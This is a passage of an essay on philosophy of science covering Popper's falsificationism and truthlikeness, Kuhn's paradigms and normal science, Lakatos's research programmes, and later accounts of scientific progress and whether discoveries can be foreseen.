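# Popper, Kuhn and Lakatos on scientific progress, and whether discoveries can be foreseen

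## What it would mean for progress to have a structure

Most people who study science hold that on the whole it improves. Philosophers have long asked whether the improvement follows a regular pattern, and whether someone who knew the pattern could predict where research is heading. People still argue over the answers of three twentieth-century writers. Karl Popper (1902–1994), a Viennese who taught at the London School of Economics, held that scientists advance by proposing bold theories and trying to refute them. Thomas Kuhn (1922–1996), an American physicist who became a historian of science, described revolutions separating long periods of settled work within a paradigm, a community's shared achievements and commitments. Imre Lakatos (1922–1974), a Hungarian émigré and Popper's colleague in London, described competition between research programmes, each a series of theories with a core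 that its adherents refuse to give up.

In this debate, "progress" means improvement in what science knows, explains or can solve. Larger budgets, better training and useful inventions may contribute to progress or result from it, but they are not part of it.

### The picture they were answering

Popper, Kuhn and Lakatos all argued against the view that science grows by adding one established truth to another. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Scientific Progress* (2002), the philosopher Ilkka Niiniluoto traces this view to the seventeenth century, when Francis Bacon and René Descartes both taught that the right method would guarantee new truths. As late as 1936, the historian George Sarton called the pursuit of positive knowledge the only human activity that is "truly cumulative and progressive". On this view, scientists never have to give up an established result, and future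 science will contain everything in present science plus new truths.

David Hume had already identified the logical problem in the eighteenth century. No run of observed cases entails a general law, because even after a thousand white swans the next may be black. Replying that such reasoning has worked well so far does not help, since that reply is itself an inference from past cases to future ones. This is the problem of induction, and it also applies to theories about science, such as one that finds a pattern in four centuries of physics and predicts that it will continue.

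The history of science also fits poorly with the idea that progress is accumulation. Astronomers abandoned Ptolemy's Earth-centred system outright, and Newton's mechanics, which most scientists took to be true for two centuries, gave way to relativity and quantum theory. Even when Newton absorbed the laws of Galileo and Kepler, the prime example of accumulation, he also corrected them. Niiniluoto points out in *Optimistic Realism about Scientific Progress* that Newton's theory explained those laws only approximately.

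### London, July 1965

The debate between the three grew out of a symposium on "Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge", held on 13 July 1965 at the International Colloquium in the Philosophy of Science at Bedford College, London. Popper chaired it, and Kuhn, whose *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* had appeared three years earlier, read a paper comparing his views with Popper's. The organisers had wanted Lakatos and Paul Feyerabend, an Austrian philosopher then at Berkeley, as the other main speakers, but neither man's paper arrived until the meeting was over, so John Watkins, another member of Popper's circle, spoke instead. Lakatos and Musgrave (1970), in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*, warned readers that the volume was a "rational reconstruction and expansion" of the discussion. Lakatos and Feyerabend finished their papers for it in 1969, the same year Kuhn finished his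 reply to critics. Lakatos had already presented his position to the Aristotelian Society in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (Lakatos, 1968), which opened with a section headed "Kuhn versus Popper".

Kuhn began with how much he and Popper agreed on. Both denied that science progresses by accretion and that there are rules for inferring correct theories from facts. Theories, Kuhn wrote, are "imaginative posits, invented in one piece for application to nature". They disagreed about what scientists do most of the time. Popper's favourite examples were tests that put a whole theory at risk, such as the 1919 eclipse expedition, which tested Einstein's theory of gravitation. Kuhn answered that such tests are very rare. In what he called normal science, scientists solve puzzles within a paradigm, and a failed test counts against the scientist's own guess or skill,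 not against the accepted theory.

Lakatos's most quoted complaint was that Kuhn's account makes a scientific revolution "a matter for mob psychology". The remark comes from the paper he completed four years after the conference, though a post on the Cambridge University Press blog places it at the conference itself. Kuhn rejected the charge, replying that making trained scientists the highest court of appeal in a choice between theories does not imply that they could have chosen any theory they liked.

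### Three questions

Much of the misunderstanding in the 1970 volume comes from confusing three questions: whether scientific change follows a repeating pattern, whether that pattern makes the change an improvement, and whether knowing the pattern lets anyone foresee what comes next. Answering yes to one does not answer the other two.

Kuhn himself gave the clearest example of a pattern of development without progress. He observed that painting and philosophy also develop through traditions that revolutions break up, and that historians had noticed this long before anyone saw it in science. Yet people contrast these fields with the sciences because they do not steadily advance. Feyerabend went further, arguing that everything Kuhn had written about normal science is also true of organised crime. The professional safebreaker knows the existing types of safe, devotes himself to the quirks of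 the one in front of him, and takes the blame when he fails. Feyerabend thought Kuhn had left out the aim of science, whereas the safebreaker at least knows that his aim is money.

Kuhn conceded the resemblance but denied that it did any harm. His four conditions for a mature science included concrete predictions that consistently succeed for some class of phenomena and a theory that suggests how to improve those predictions, and he did not mind if other parts of his description also fitted bank robbers. But Feyerabend's underlying point stands, because "progress" is a word of appraisal, and applying it requires a standard that the sequence of events alone does not provide. When asked whether he was describing scientists or instructing them, Kuhn answered that he was doing both. He argued that if a way of working serves an essential function, and nobody knows another way that would serve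 it, then scientists who want to improve knowledge should work that way. The argument is fair, but it assumes that the results are improvements.

Someone could know the structure of progress and still be unable to foresee discoveries. A physician may know the stages of a disease without being able to say when a patient will pass from one to the next, and a historian might know that crises precede revolutions without having any idea which theory will prevail.

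### What might be foreseen

Before asking whether discoveries can be predicted, we need to say what is being predicted, which means distinguishing five things. "Framework" here is a neutral word for what Kuhn called a paradigm and Lakatos called a research programme.

1. The next result within a framework. Kuhn's normal science gives the forecaster most to work with here, because accepted theory defines the puzzle and assures the scientist that, with enough ingenuity, it has a solution.
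2. The next topic to attract work. This can come apart from progress altogether. Rowbottom, in *Scientific Progress*, cites polywater, a supposed new form of water on which scientists wrote hundreds of papers around 1970 before concluding that it did not exist. A good forecaster of topics would have seen the papers coming.
3. The date of an advance. Kuhn was confident that some fields then without settled theory would "surely" mature into sciences as others had, and he named neither a field nor a year.
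4. The winner among rival frameworks. This was Kuhn's challenge to Lakatos, who had told scientists to stay with progressive programmes and leave degenerating ones. Kuhn asked for criteria that a scientist could use at the time, and said that without them Lakatos had told scientists nothing.
5. The content of a framework nobody has yet conceived. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Change* notes that Kuhn had little to say about where new theories come from, beyond remarking that attempts to solve a stubborn anomaly drift away from the accepted model until the beginnings of an alternative appear.

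A forecaster can use today's vocabulary to name a result, a topic, a date or an existing rival theory, but she can't describe an unconceived framework in any detail without conceiving it. Kuhn's procedure for choosing between rival theories does not yield a forecast either. He wrote that a field should train its ablest people, instill its values in them, and let them choose. He expected them to disagree and thought this useful, because a community whose members back different theories is less exposed if one of them is wrong.

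### What counts as an improvement

Even if the question of pattern were settled, we would still need to know what makes a later theory better than an earlier one. Philosophers now divide over four answers, which Dellsén compares in *Scientific Progress* using successive models of the atom. John Dalton thought atoms were indivisible; J. J. Thomson proposed that they contain electrons; Ernest Rutherford placed the positive charge in a nucleus; Niels Bohr placed the electrons in fixed orbits; and Erwin Schrödinger replaced the orbits with quantum mechanics. Nearly everyone counts each step as an advance, but the earlier models are all, strictly speaking, false, so the advance cannot simply have been the discovery of a true theory.

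Niiniluoto's answer is that progress consists in greater truthlikeness: a false theory can be closer to the whole truth than another false theory. Popper had the idea first, but his definition failed to rank false theories against one another. Niiniluoto starts from all the complete answers to a question that a given language can express, of which exactly one, written C*, is true. A theory H leaves some of the answers open. Its truthlikeness is

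Tr(H, C*) = 1 − (a × Dmin + b × Dsum),

where Dmin is the distance from the truth to the nearest answer left open, Dsum adds up the distances of all the answers left open (as a share of the total for every possible answer), and the weights a and b express how much one cares about coming close and about excluding large errors. A step from H to H′ is progress if Tr rises.

One of Niiniluoto's examples shows that progress in this sense differs from accumulating truths. Suppose the question is how many planets there are, the true answer is 8, and a false theory says "9 or 20". Adding the true information that the number is 8 or 20 leaves only "20". If the candidates run from 0 to 20, with a at two-thirds and b at one-third, Tr drops from about 0.93 to about 0.56, below the 0.67 for a theory that leaves every number open. Since nobody knows C* in advance, scientists can only estimate Tr, by averaging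 over the possible truths, weighted by how probable the evidence makes each one. Niiniluoto therefore allows that apparent progress may differ from real progress.

The great strength of the account is that it explains how each atomic model could be false and still be closer to the truth than the one before. The most persistent objection comes from the philosopher David Miller, who argued that the ranking depends on the language used to state the theories, so the same step can be an advance in one vocabulary and a retreat in another. Niiniluoto's remedy is to translate both theories into a common, richer language. That may work for Rutherford's and Bohr's models, but it is least likely to work for revolutions, where Kuhn denied that complete translation is possible.

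In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), the American philosopher Larry Laudan built on Kuhn's idea of science as puzzle-solving and defined progress without reference to truth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he measured a theory's effectiveness by the number and importance of the empirical problems it solves, minus the number and importance of the anomalies and conceptual problems it generates. An anomaly, for Laudan, is a problem that the theory fails to solve but a rival solves. Conceptual problems include contradictions within a theory and conflicts with other things its users accept. The research tradition, Laudan's counterpart to a paradigm, determines what counts as a problem and what counts as a solution. On this view, Bohr's model was progress because it explained why hydrogen emits light only at certain wavelengths, which Rutherford's model could not. Laudan's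 account also allows a field to advance without a new theory, as when its members decide that an old unsolved problem was never a genuine one.

Laudan's view has the advantage that scientists can tell whether they are making progress. He thought nobody could check whether a theory is true, and that a rational enterprise should not have a goal it could not recognise reaching. But his view has a serious drawback. Dellsén observes in *The Noetic Approach* that medieval theories of bloodletting solved what physicians of the day took to be a real problem, namely why bleeding cures most diseases. Laudan's formula counts these theories as progress even though bleeding does not cure most diseases. It is also unclear how to count problems. The orbit of Mars might be one problem for Newtonian mechanics, or infinitely many, one for each moment at which someone could ask where the planet is.

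For Bird (2007), in *What is Scientific Progress?*, progress is the accumulation of scientific knowledge, and knowledge requires a belief that is true and justified. His best argument is a thought experiment about the French physicist René Blondlot, who in the early twentieth century believed, on worthless observations, in a radiation he called N-rays. If something matching his description had turned out by luck to exist, his belief would have been true, but Bird thinks it would be plainly wrong to credit him with progress. Rowbottom replies that the historical Blondlot held many false beliefs about his evidence, which might outweigh one lucky truth, so the case is less clear than it looks. Dellsén, in *Scientific Progress Without Justification*, objects that requiring justification would disqualify many episodes generally regarded as model advances. One example is Einstein's 1905 explanation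 of Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a fluid, which rested on a kinetic theory of heat that was still highly speculative.

In *Scientific Progress* (2016), Dellsén proposed that science progresses by increasing understanding, which happens when scientists grasp how to explain or predict more of the world correctly. He has since shifted the emphasis to the public, arguing that research makes progress on a phenomenon when the information it makes available lets people form a more accurate and comprehensive model of what the phenomenon does and does not depend on. Two examples support his focus on understanding. In Maine between 2000 and 2009, the divorce rate closely tracked margarine consumption, a truth that explains nothing. Newton's derivation of Kepler's laws explained a great deal, although it added no truthlikeness because it followed logically from theories already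 accepted. Bird's counterexample is the discovery of X-rays in 1895, which few would deny was progress even though it didn't show what depended on what.

All four accounts are ways of judging a scientific step after someone has taken it. Niiniluoto explicitly says that his assumes nothing about the future behaviour of science. But the choice between them affects what a forecaster is trying to predict. If Dellsén is right, some of the next advances will be derivations from theories that scientists already hold, which may be fairly easy to foresee. An advance may instead be a change in which problems a field thinks matter, if Laudan is right.

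### Evidence

Several kinds of evidence bear on the three questions, some more on one question than on another. Philosophical argument can show that some forecast is impossible in principle, or that a definition has absurd consequences. Historical case studies test whether the pattern exists, but the historian has to decide which episodes and behaviour count as essential. Kuhn admitted that his own theory guided that choice and that his argument was to that extent circular, though he did not think it viciously so. Records of who discovered what, and when, are less open to such selection, especially where two people made the same discovery independently.

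Publication data cover far more of science than any historian can read, and they show where work is going. Niiniluoto cautions that counts of papers and citations ignore what the papers contain, so a much-cited paper has moved its field, but possibly in the wrong direction. Experiments and computer simulations let researchers vary one condition at a time, such as how many scientists pursue each rival theory, but in a setting much simpler than a laboratory. The most direct evidence about foresight is a forecast that someone wrote down beforehand and compared with what happened, because a historian who explains a discovery afterwards already knows which of the possible next steps scientists took.

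## Popper: progress by conjecture and refutation

Popper thought Hume was right about induction. Other philosophers who agreed with Hume usually looked for a weaker kind of support that observations could give a law, such as making it probable. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, a translation of his 1934 book, Popper (1959) argued that science doesn't need any such support. In his view, scientists guess at laws and then try to refute them, and neither activity requires induction.

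### One counter-instance is enough

If a prediction entailed by a theory fails, the theory must be false. A successful prediction does not prove the theory, because false theories also entail many true predictions. For example, a single planet on a non-elliptical path would refute the claim that every planet moves in an ellipse, but a thousand planets on ellipses would not prove it.

Because of this asymmetry, Popper read every law as a prohibition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that "all As are X" means the same as "there is no A that is not X", and that the conservation of energy amounts to the claim that there are no perpetual motion machines. A theory is falsifiable if it rules out some possible observation. Confirming cases are easy to find, and Popper pointed to the "stupendous mass of empirical evidence" that astrologers had drawn from horoscopes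 and biographies.

Some of Popper's opponents hoped to justify inferring laws from cases by adding a premise, a principle of induction. Popper replied that if we learn this principle from experience, we need a higher principle to justify it, then another above that, without end. If we do not learn it from experience, we are asserting something about the world before we have any evidence. He also noted that if experience could refute the principle, the first false law anyone inferred from it would do so, and every advance in science would refute it again. Claiming only that laws are probable doesn't help, because whatever principle assigns the probabilities needs the same justification.

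Refutation is simple in logic but harder in a laboratory, where instruments can be faulty and observers can make mistakes. A law is contradicted by a statement that a particular thing exists at a particular place. Popper called this a basic statement, and scientists have to decide whether to accept it. He compared them to a jury, whose verdict follows rules but may still be mistaken. Anyone may test the statement further, but testing has to stop somewhere. Lakatos saw that if scientists can wrongly accept a counter-instance, they can reject a true theory and keep a false one. A single counter-instance therefore refutes a law only if other people can check it and the field has accepted it.

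In later work Popper described the growth of knowledge as a repeating cycle, which he wrote as

P1 → TT → EE → P2.

P1 is a problem, TT a tentative theory meant to solve it, EE the elimination of error by criticism and testing, and P2 the new problem that comes out of the criticism. Kepler's work on the planets fits the scheme well. He wanted to know what path a planet follows, and he tried a circle. The recorded positions ruled the circle out, which left him with the problem of finding a curve that fit. The ellipse then raised the question of why a planet should move in one, which Newton took up. Popper started the cycle with a problem rather than an observation because he thought scientists observe with some problem already in mind.

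### Why the bolder guess is better

Popper recommended that a scientist with two untested hypotheses start with the less likely one, and he used orbits to explain why. Three points fix a circle, so three recorded positions of a planet can't refute the hypothesis that its orbit is circular, but a fourth position off the circle can. Fixing a parabola takes four points and fixing an ellipse takes five, so refuting them takes at least five and six positions respectively. Popper called the number of points needed to fix a type of curve its dimension. The lower the dimension, the fewer observations it takes to refute a false hypothesis.

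The dimension is also the number of quantities that a scientist may freely adjust to make the curve fit. Popper proposed that when people call one theory simpler than another, they mean, or ought to mean, that it has fewer of these quantities. Earlier writers had appealed to taste or convenience to justify trying simple theories first, but Popper could argue that simple theories are the easiest to refute. The same reasoning led him to demand better measurement, because rival curves may be impossible to tell apart within a reading's margin of error, and a finer instrument narrows that margin.

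A circle is an ellipse with equal axes, so any observation showing that an orbit is not an ellipse also shows that it is not a circle, while some observations rule out only the circle. In Popper's terms, the circle hypothesis has more content because it rules out more. It is also less probable, since an orbit can't be more likely to be a circle than to be an ellipse. Popper concluded that people who value high probability above all should say very little, or preferably nothing. Scope has the same effect as precision, so a claim about all planets is at greater risk of refutation than the same claim about Mars alone.

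Popper thought Kepler owed part of his success to starting with the circle hypothesis. He called its unequivocal failure Kepler's "first real success", and he suspected that someone who started with a hypothesis harder to test might have got no result at all. The example does not show that Kepler followed Popper's rule, since Popper granted that Kepler chose the circle out of a belief in perfection. Popper also granted that Kepler might have found his laws in another way.

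### Corroboration and the engineer's question

Popper called a theory corroborated if it had survived serious attempts to refute it. The severity of the tests matters more than their number. Popper compared "all crows are black" with the hypothesis that the electron has the charge measured by the American physicist Robert Millikan, (4.774 ± 0.005) × 10⁻¹⁰ electrostatic units. People have observed black crows far more often than physicists have measured the electron's charge, yet he judged Millikan's hypothesis better corroborated because such an exact value could easily have turned out wrong. Palmists' successful predictions do not corroborate their theories, because the predictions are vague enough to come true anyway. Once a theory has passed a few tests, more of the same kind add little, though success in a new field may add a great deal.

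Popper denied that corroboration is a kind of probability. He considered several ways of defining a hypothesis's probability by counting its successes and found each absurd. Under one definition, a hypothesis that failed every second test would have a probability of one half, even though it is false. He also disagreed with the economist John Maynard Keynes, whose 1921 treatise on probability treated it as irrelevant whether a hypothesis came before or after the evidence for it. Popper replied that if scientists valued security most, they could stop at their observations and never propose a theory.

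A theory's corroboration is always as of a particular date, because it describes how the theory stands in relation to the results scientists have accepted so far. It follows logically from the theory and those results, so it contains no information about future results. Popper therefore accepted that a theory's past success, however great, does not predict that it will go on succeeding.

Many critics rejected Popper's view that corroboration only records a theory's past performance. Suppose an engineer must choose between two theories for calculating the load a bridge will bear, one well corroborated and the other untried. Everybody would choose the corroborated one, but the American philosopher Wesley Salmon asked what reason a follower of Popper could give for the choice. If corroboration only records past performance, it is no ground for expecting the bridge to stand. If it is a ground,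 then we are inferring the future from the past, which is induction. Popper answered that acting on the best-tested theory is rational, since we have nothing better to go on than critical discussion, but that this gives us no good reason to expect success. The answer is consistent but offers little reassurance, and Popper himself remarked that practical action is hardly conceivable without a faith that nature has regularities. He shared this faith and classed it as metaphysics, but it plays the same role that a principle of induction plays for other philosophers.

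Norton (2025), in *Why Falsifiability does not Demarcate Science from Pseudoscience*, takes the inductive side without reservation. He argues that good science is distinguished by the strength of the evidence for it, and that falsifiability is too easy to achieve to count for much. In the nineteenth century, Samuel Rowbotham and Alex Gleason described the Earth as a flat disc with the North Pole at its centre. On such a disc the southern tips of Africa and South America lie much farther apart than on a globe, which any sailor could check, so the theory was falsifiable even though it was preposterous. Popper could fairly reply that being falsifiable only qualifies a theory for testing, and that this one failed its tests.

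Norton's example from evolutionary biology is harder to deal with. Biologists use fossils and the age of the rocks that contain them to work out the order in which species appeared, and prediction plays a small part. A determined Popperian can restate this chronology as a bold guess that one misplaced fossil would refute. That may describe its logic correctly, but it leaves out why biologists believe the chronology.

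### Closer to the truth

In *Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1962) presented his essays as variations on the theme that we can learn from our mistakes. He needed to explain how refuting one theory after another could amount to progress. He proposed that a false theory can have more truthlikeness than the false theory it replaces.

Popper defined closeness to the truth by sorting a theory's logical consequences. The true ones make up its truth content and the false ones its falsity content. Theory A is closer to the truth than theory B if A keeps all of B's true consequences, adds no false ones, and either gains a true consequence or drops a false one. Suppose today is hot, rainy and windy. The theory "it is cold and rainy" then has "it is rainy" in its truth content and "it is cold" in its falsity content.

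In 1974 the logician Pavel Tichý and the philosopher David Miller independently proved that no false theory can meet these conditions relative to another false theory. Oddie and Cevolani (2022) give the proof in two parts in *Why Popper's definition of truthlikeness fails*.

First, suppose that A and B are both false and that A has a true consequence, a, which B lacks.

1. Since A is false, it also has some false consequence, f.
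2. So A entails "a and f", which is false because f is false.
3. B does not entail "a and f", because if it did, it would entail a.
4. So A has a false consequence that B lacks.

Suppose it is rainy but not cold. If B is "it is cold" and A is "it is cold and rainy", then A implies a truth that B does not, "it is rainy", but also a new falsehood, "it is cold and rainy".

Next, suppose that A has shed an error, so that B has a false consequence, g, which A lacks.

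1. Since A is still false, it has some false consequence, f.
2. The statement "if f then g" is true, because logicians count such a conditional as true whenever its first part is false.
3. B entails "if f then g", because B entails g.
4. A does not entail it, because A entails f, and the two together would give A the consequence g after all.
5. So A lacks a true consequence that B has.

Let B be "it is cold and dry" and A be "it is cold". If it is in fact neither cold nor dry, A drops B's false consequence "it is dry", but also its true consequence "if it is cold, it is dry".

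A false theory therefore cannot gain a true consequence without gaining a false one, or lose a false consequence without losing a true one. By Popper's definition, Newton's mechanics is no closer to the truth than Aristotle's, and no false theory is closer to the truth than a tautology such as "it is raining or it is not", which has no false consequences.

Popper admitted the mistake but did not accept that the problem was insoluble. He added that he had never meant truthlikeness to have a numerical value except in special cases, and that the idea was useful in appraising theories even without a formal definition. He was tempted to repair the definition by comparing truth contents alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) explains that, of two false theories, the logically stronger would then always count as closer to the truth, so "there are nine planets, all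 made of green cheese" would be an improvement on "there are nine planets". Anyone could then advance science by adding nonsense to a refuted theory, which is why philosophers call this the child's play objection.

Later definitions took two main approaches. Some philosophers kept Popper's method of comparing consequences but ruled most of them irrelevant. If the weather is actually hot, rainy and windy, Gerhard Schurz and Paul Weingartner's 2010 version sensibly ranks "hot and dry" above "dry", and "dry" above "cold and dry". Others followed Tichý and the Finnish philosopher Risto Hilpinen in measuring how closely the possibilities a theory allows resemble the actual world. Three yes-or-no features give eight possible states of the weather, each differing from the actual state in zero to three features. One simple measure averages these differences over the states a theory allows, so a lower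 score is better. The false theory "hot, rainy and still" scores 1 and "cold, dry and still" scores 3, while a tautology, which allows all eight states, scores 1.5. A false theory can now count as closer to the truth than both another false theory and a tautology.

Averaging can wrongly rank a true statement below a less informative true one. "Hot or dry" is more informative than "hot or dry or windy", yet its average distance from the truth is slightly greater, at 1.5 against about 1.43. Niiniluoto's formula avoids this by adding up the distances instead of averaging them. All such measures still face Miller's objection that the ranking depends on the language in which the theories are stated.

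*In Defense of the Notion of Truthlikeness* (Johansson 2016) defends Popper's idea in its informal version, without a formula, and uses it against a popular argument for pessimism, that past theories have all turned out false and so future ones will too. Johansson replies that even if this is right, it is uninteresting, because what matters in the history of science is how near the theories came to the truth. Still, if scientists treat survival of tests as a sign of nearness to the truth, they are again drawing a conclusion that goes beyond what they have observed.

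### Which assumption failed?

In 1906 the French physicist Pierre Duhem argued that refuting a theory is difficult because a theory hardly ever entails a prediction on its own. To calculate where Uranus should be, nineteenth-century astronomers needed Newton's laws, the masses and positions of the other known planets, and the assumption that no unknown body was pulling on it. To compare the result with the sky, they also had to assume that they understood their telescopes and the atmosphere. The assumptions other than Newton's laws are called auxiliary hypotheses. If a theory and its auxiliary hypotheses together entail a prediction that fails, it follows only that at least one of them is false, and that one may not be the theory.

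Uranus strayed from its calculated path. John Couch Adams in England and Urbain Le Verrier in France kept Newton's laws and gave up the assumption that astronomers knew all the planets. They worked out where another planet would have to be, and in 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune at the Berlin observatory. Popper often cited this as a severe test that Newton's theory had passed. Lakatos argued that if Galle had seen nothing, astronomers could have blamed the atmosphere or supposed that a belt of asteroids hid the planet, and nobody would have abandoned Newton's theory. If Lakatos is right, the search tested the prediction of a new planet but hardly tested the theory.

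Popper had two answers to Duhem. The first was that criticism is always piecemeal. Scientists take some background knowledge for granted while they test the rest, and they can question it later. Repeated tests usually show which part is wrong. This often works. If the same discrepancy turns up with different telescopes in different countries, the telescopes are probably not the cause.

His second answer was that scientists have to agree on a rule for which changes to allow, since it is always logically possible to save a theory by changing some other assumption. Popper told them to use auxiliary hypotheses sparingly, to prefer those that make the whole system easier to refute, and to reject ad hoc changes, which serve only to absorb an awkward result. He approved of Wolfgang Pauli's exclusion principle, which bars two electrons in an atom from sharing the same state, because it made the older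 quantum theory more precise and so more testable. By contrast, he thought that Marxism had begun with real predictions and that, when these failed, its followers added assumptions to make it agree with whatever had happened.

The rule permits the Neptune hypothesis, since anyone with a good enough telescope could look for the planet. It also permits Vulcan, a planet closer to the Sun than Mercury, which Le Verrier proposed in the same way to explain a small irregularity in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers searched for Vulcan in vain for decades, and Einstein's theory of gravitation eventually explained the irregularity without it. Popper's rule rightly permits both hypotheses, because both were testable. But an astronomer in 1860 could not have used it to tell that one anomaly required a new planet and the other a new theory of gravitation. The rule also does not limit how many testable rescues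 scientists may try before they give up a theory. Lakatos took this as a reason to appraise a whole series of theories instead of a single one.

### Where theories come from

Popper's rules apply to a theory only after somebody has proposed it. He left the question of how scientists get their ideas to psychology, and wrote that "there is no such thing as a logical method of having new ideas". He thought every discovery contains an irrational element, and he quoted Einstein's remark that no logical path leads to the most general laws.

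Once the idea exists, testing proceeds by steps that anyone can follow. Scientists check whether the theory contradicts itself, whether it rules anything out, and whether it would be an advance on existing theories if it survived. Then they deduce predictions from it, preferring those that the current theory contradicts, as physicists did when they tested the bending of starlight during the 1919 eclipse.

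A forecaster who trusts this account can do fairly well at short range. Given two rival theories, she can work out which observations would decide between them and expect scientists to look for those observations. She can also predict something about theories nobody has thought of yet, because Popper required a new theory to explain the successes of the old one as well as its failure. If the sun did not rise tomorrow, he wrote, physicists would need new laws that explained both its absence and every earlier sunrise. The old theory is often a limiting case of the new one, as Newton's mechanics is of special relativity for bodies that move much more slowly than light. Whatever replaces today's best theories will therefore have to agree with them, at least approximately, wherever they have passed their tests.

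Known observations limit which theories are possible but don't identify the right one. An astronomer in 1600 could have said that the true orbit of Mars must pass close to the recorded positions. But an unlimited number of curves pass through any finite set of points, and Popper's advice to start with the one that is easiest to refute would have led her to try a circle before an ellipse. Popper later argued separately that no society can scientifically predict its own future knowledge.

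## Kuhn: normal science, crisis and revolution

Popper expected scientists to give up a theory when it fails a serious test. Kuhn (1962), in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, replied that historians had found nothing resembling this. Scientists keep using a theory despite its failed predictions, sometimes for generations, and abandon it only when they have another to put in its place.

Kuhn came to this view by reading old science. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas S. Kuhn (1922—1996)*, he tried to make sense of Aristotle's *Physics* in 1947 while helping to prepare a history-based science course at Harvard. Aristotle's account of motion seemed hopeless until Kuhn stopped reading it with Newton's categories in mind, and then it suddenly made sense. He concluded that the defenders of old theories were working on their own problems by their own standards,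 not making clumsy attempts at modern theories, and that they held their theories for the same sorts of reasons that scientists have today.

### From rival schools to a shared paradigm

In Kuhn's sequence, a field begins with several schools that disagree about fundamentals. Before Newton, some writers thought light was particles coming from objects, others thought it was a change in the medium between the object and the eye, and no view won general acceptance. Each author had to build the subject up from its foundations and could choose whichever observations suited him. Without an agreed theory, nobody knows which facts matter. Seventeenth-century compilers of facts about heat listed the warmth of dung heaps alongside heating by mixture. Early compilers of electrical facts almost never recorded that chaff drawn to a rubbed glass rod bounces off again, because the bounce looked like a mechanical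 effect.

In the study of electricity, a first paradigm replaced the competing schools between about 1740 and 1780. Experimenters who thought of electricity as a fluid tried to bottle it, and at least two of them independently produced the Leyden jar, a device for storing charge. Benjamin Franklin's explanation of the jar won over most of the next generation, although his theory never quite accounted for the repulsion between two negatively charged bodies. A first paradigm can have such gaps as long as it solves a few problems strikingly better than its rivals and leaves its adherents plenty to do. Electrical researchers could now take the foundations for granted, and they began writing articles for each other instead of books for the educated public.

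In a postscript dated 1969, Kuhn admitted that he had put part of this badly. He wrote that the early schools have paradigms too, but when a field matures, it acquires a kind of paradigm that provides challenging puzzles and clues to their solution.

### Two meanings of "paradigm"

Kuhn used his central term, "paradigm", very loosely. Margaret Masterman, a Cambridge linguist who sympathised with his account, counted at least twenty-one senses of it in the book. In her paper for the 1970 volume on the London debate, she sorted them into metaphysical outlooks, social habits and concrete things that scientists use, such as textbooks or instruments. She thought the concrete things were the most important, because scientists can work with them before they have a theory.

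Kuhn's postscript reduced the senses of "paradigm" to two. A *disciplinary matrix* is everything the members of a specialty share that explains why they understand each other so well. It includes formulas such as Newton's second law, models such as the picture of gas molecules as tiny billiard balls, and values such as a preference for quantitative predictions. The second sense is one part of this matrix, the *exemplars*, or solved problems from which students learn their trade. Kuhn thought "paradigm" was the right word for these, and he considered them the most novel and least understood part of his book.

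Students often report that they understood a chapter perfectly but cannot do the problems at the end. Kuhn's explanation was that a law such as *f = ma* (force equals mass times acceleration) is a sketch, which the student must rewrite for each case. For a body falling a distance *s* under gravity it becomes *mg = m(d²s/dt²)*. For a pendulum of length *l* at an angle *θ* it becomes *mg sin θ = −ml(d²θ/dt²)*. A student learns to write new versions by seeing that a new situation is like one already solved, and nobody can give her complete rules for what counts as alike.

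Researchers work in the same way. Galileo found that a ball rolling down one slope gains just enough speed to climb to its original height on another. Christiaan Huygens solved the motion of an extended pendulum by treating it as many small weights, each of which would rise as Galileo's ball did if the bonds between them broke in mid-swing. Daniel Bernoulli then calculated how fast water leaves a tank by treating the water's particles as Huygens had treated the weights. Scientists can share exemplars without sharing a full set of beliefs, so nineteenth-century chemists could work together on the proportions in which elements combine while disagreeing, sometimes fiercely, about whether atoms existed.

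### Normal science and what it lets people expect

Kuhn called most research "mopping up". Some of it measures quantities that the paradigm has made important, such as the positions of stars. Some brings theory and observation into agreement in new areas. For example, George Atwood built a machine to give the first unequivocal demonstration of Newton's second law, almost a century after Newton published it. The rest makes the theory itself more precise or extends it to new cases.

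Kuhn compared these puzzles to jigsaws, which have rules and a guaranteed solution. Finding a cure for cancer matters far more than solving most puzzles, but it may not count as a puzzle, since there may be no cure. Scientists are patient when they fail to solve a puzzle. For sixty years, calculations from Newton's theory gave only half the observed movement of the Moon's perigee, the point in its orbit nearest the Earth. A few people proposed changing the law of gravitation, but hardly anyone took them seriously, and in 1750 Alexis Clairaut showed that the mistake was in the mathematics.

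Researchers often know roughly what they will find. When physicists measure a wavelength, Kuhn wrote, "everything but the most esoteric detail of the result is known in advance". Charles-Augustin de Coulomb's finding that electrical force falls off with the square of the distance surprised nobody, and several of his contemporaries had predicted it. It was harder to foresee how to get the result, which took special apparatus. For Kuhn, the attraction of normal research lies in working out how to reach the expected result.

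Kuhn's evidence could make research look more predictable than it is, though, if scientists dismiss results outside the expected range as botched experiments and forget them. Earlier experimenters, for example, measured electrical attraction with ordinary pan balances and got irregular results, to which their colleagues paid little attention. Kuhn also argued from examples and did not count how often scientists' expectations came true.

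### How an anomaly becomes a crisis

Normal scientists aren't looking for surprises, yet Kuhn thought their work was unusually good at producing them, because only someone who knows exactly what to expect can notice a small departure from it. Expectation can also hide the departure. In 1949 the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman showed people playing cards very briefly, and then for longer and longer. Some cards had the wrong colour, such as a red six of spades. At first people confidently named these as ordinary cards. With more time they became uneasy, and most then suddenly saw what was wrong. But even with forty times the exposure they needed for ordinary cards, they still got more than a tenth of the false ones wrong. Kuhn admitted that the experiment was only suggestive, since it could not show that trained researchers observe in this way.

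Most anomalies do not lead to a crisis. Newton's theory, for example, gave the wrong speed for sound until experiments on heat, done for a different purpose, removed the discrepancy. Kuhn found no general rule for when an anomaly becomes serious. It may do so because it contradicts a basic assumption or obstructs practical work, as errors in astronomy obstructed calendar reform before Copernicus.

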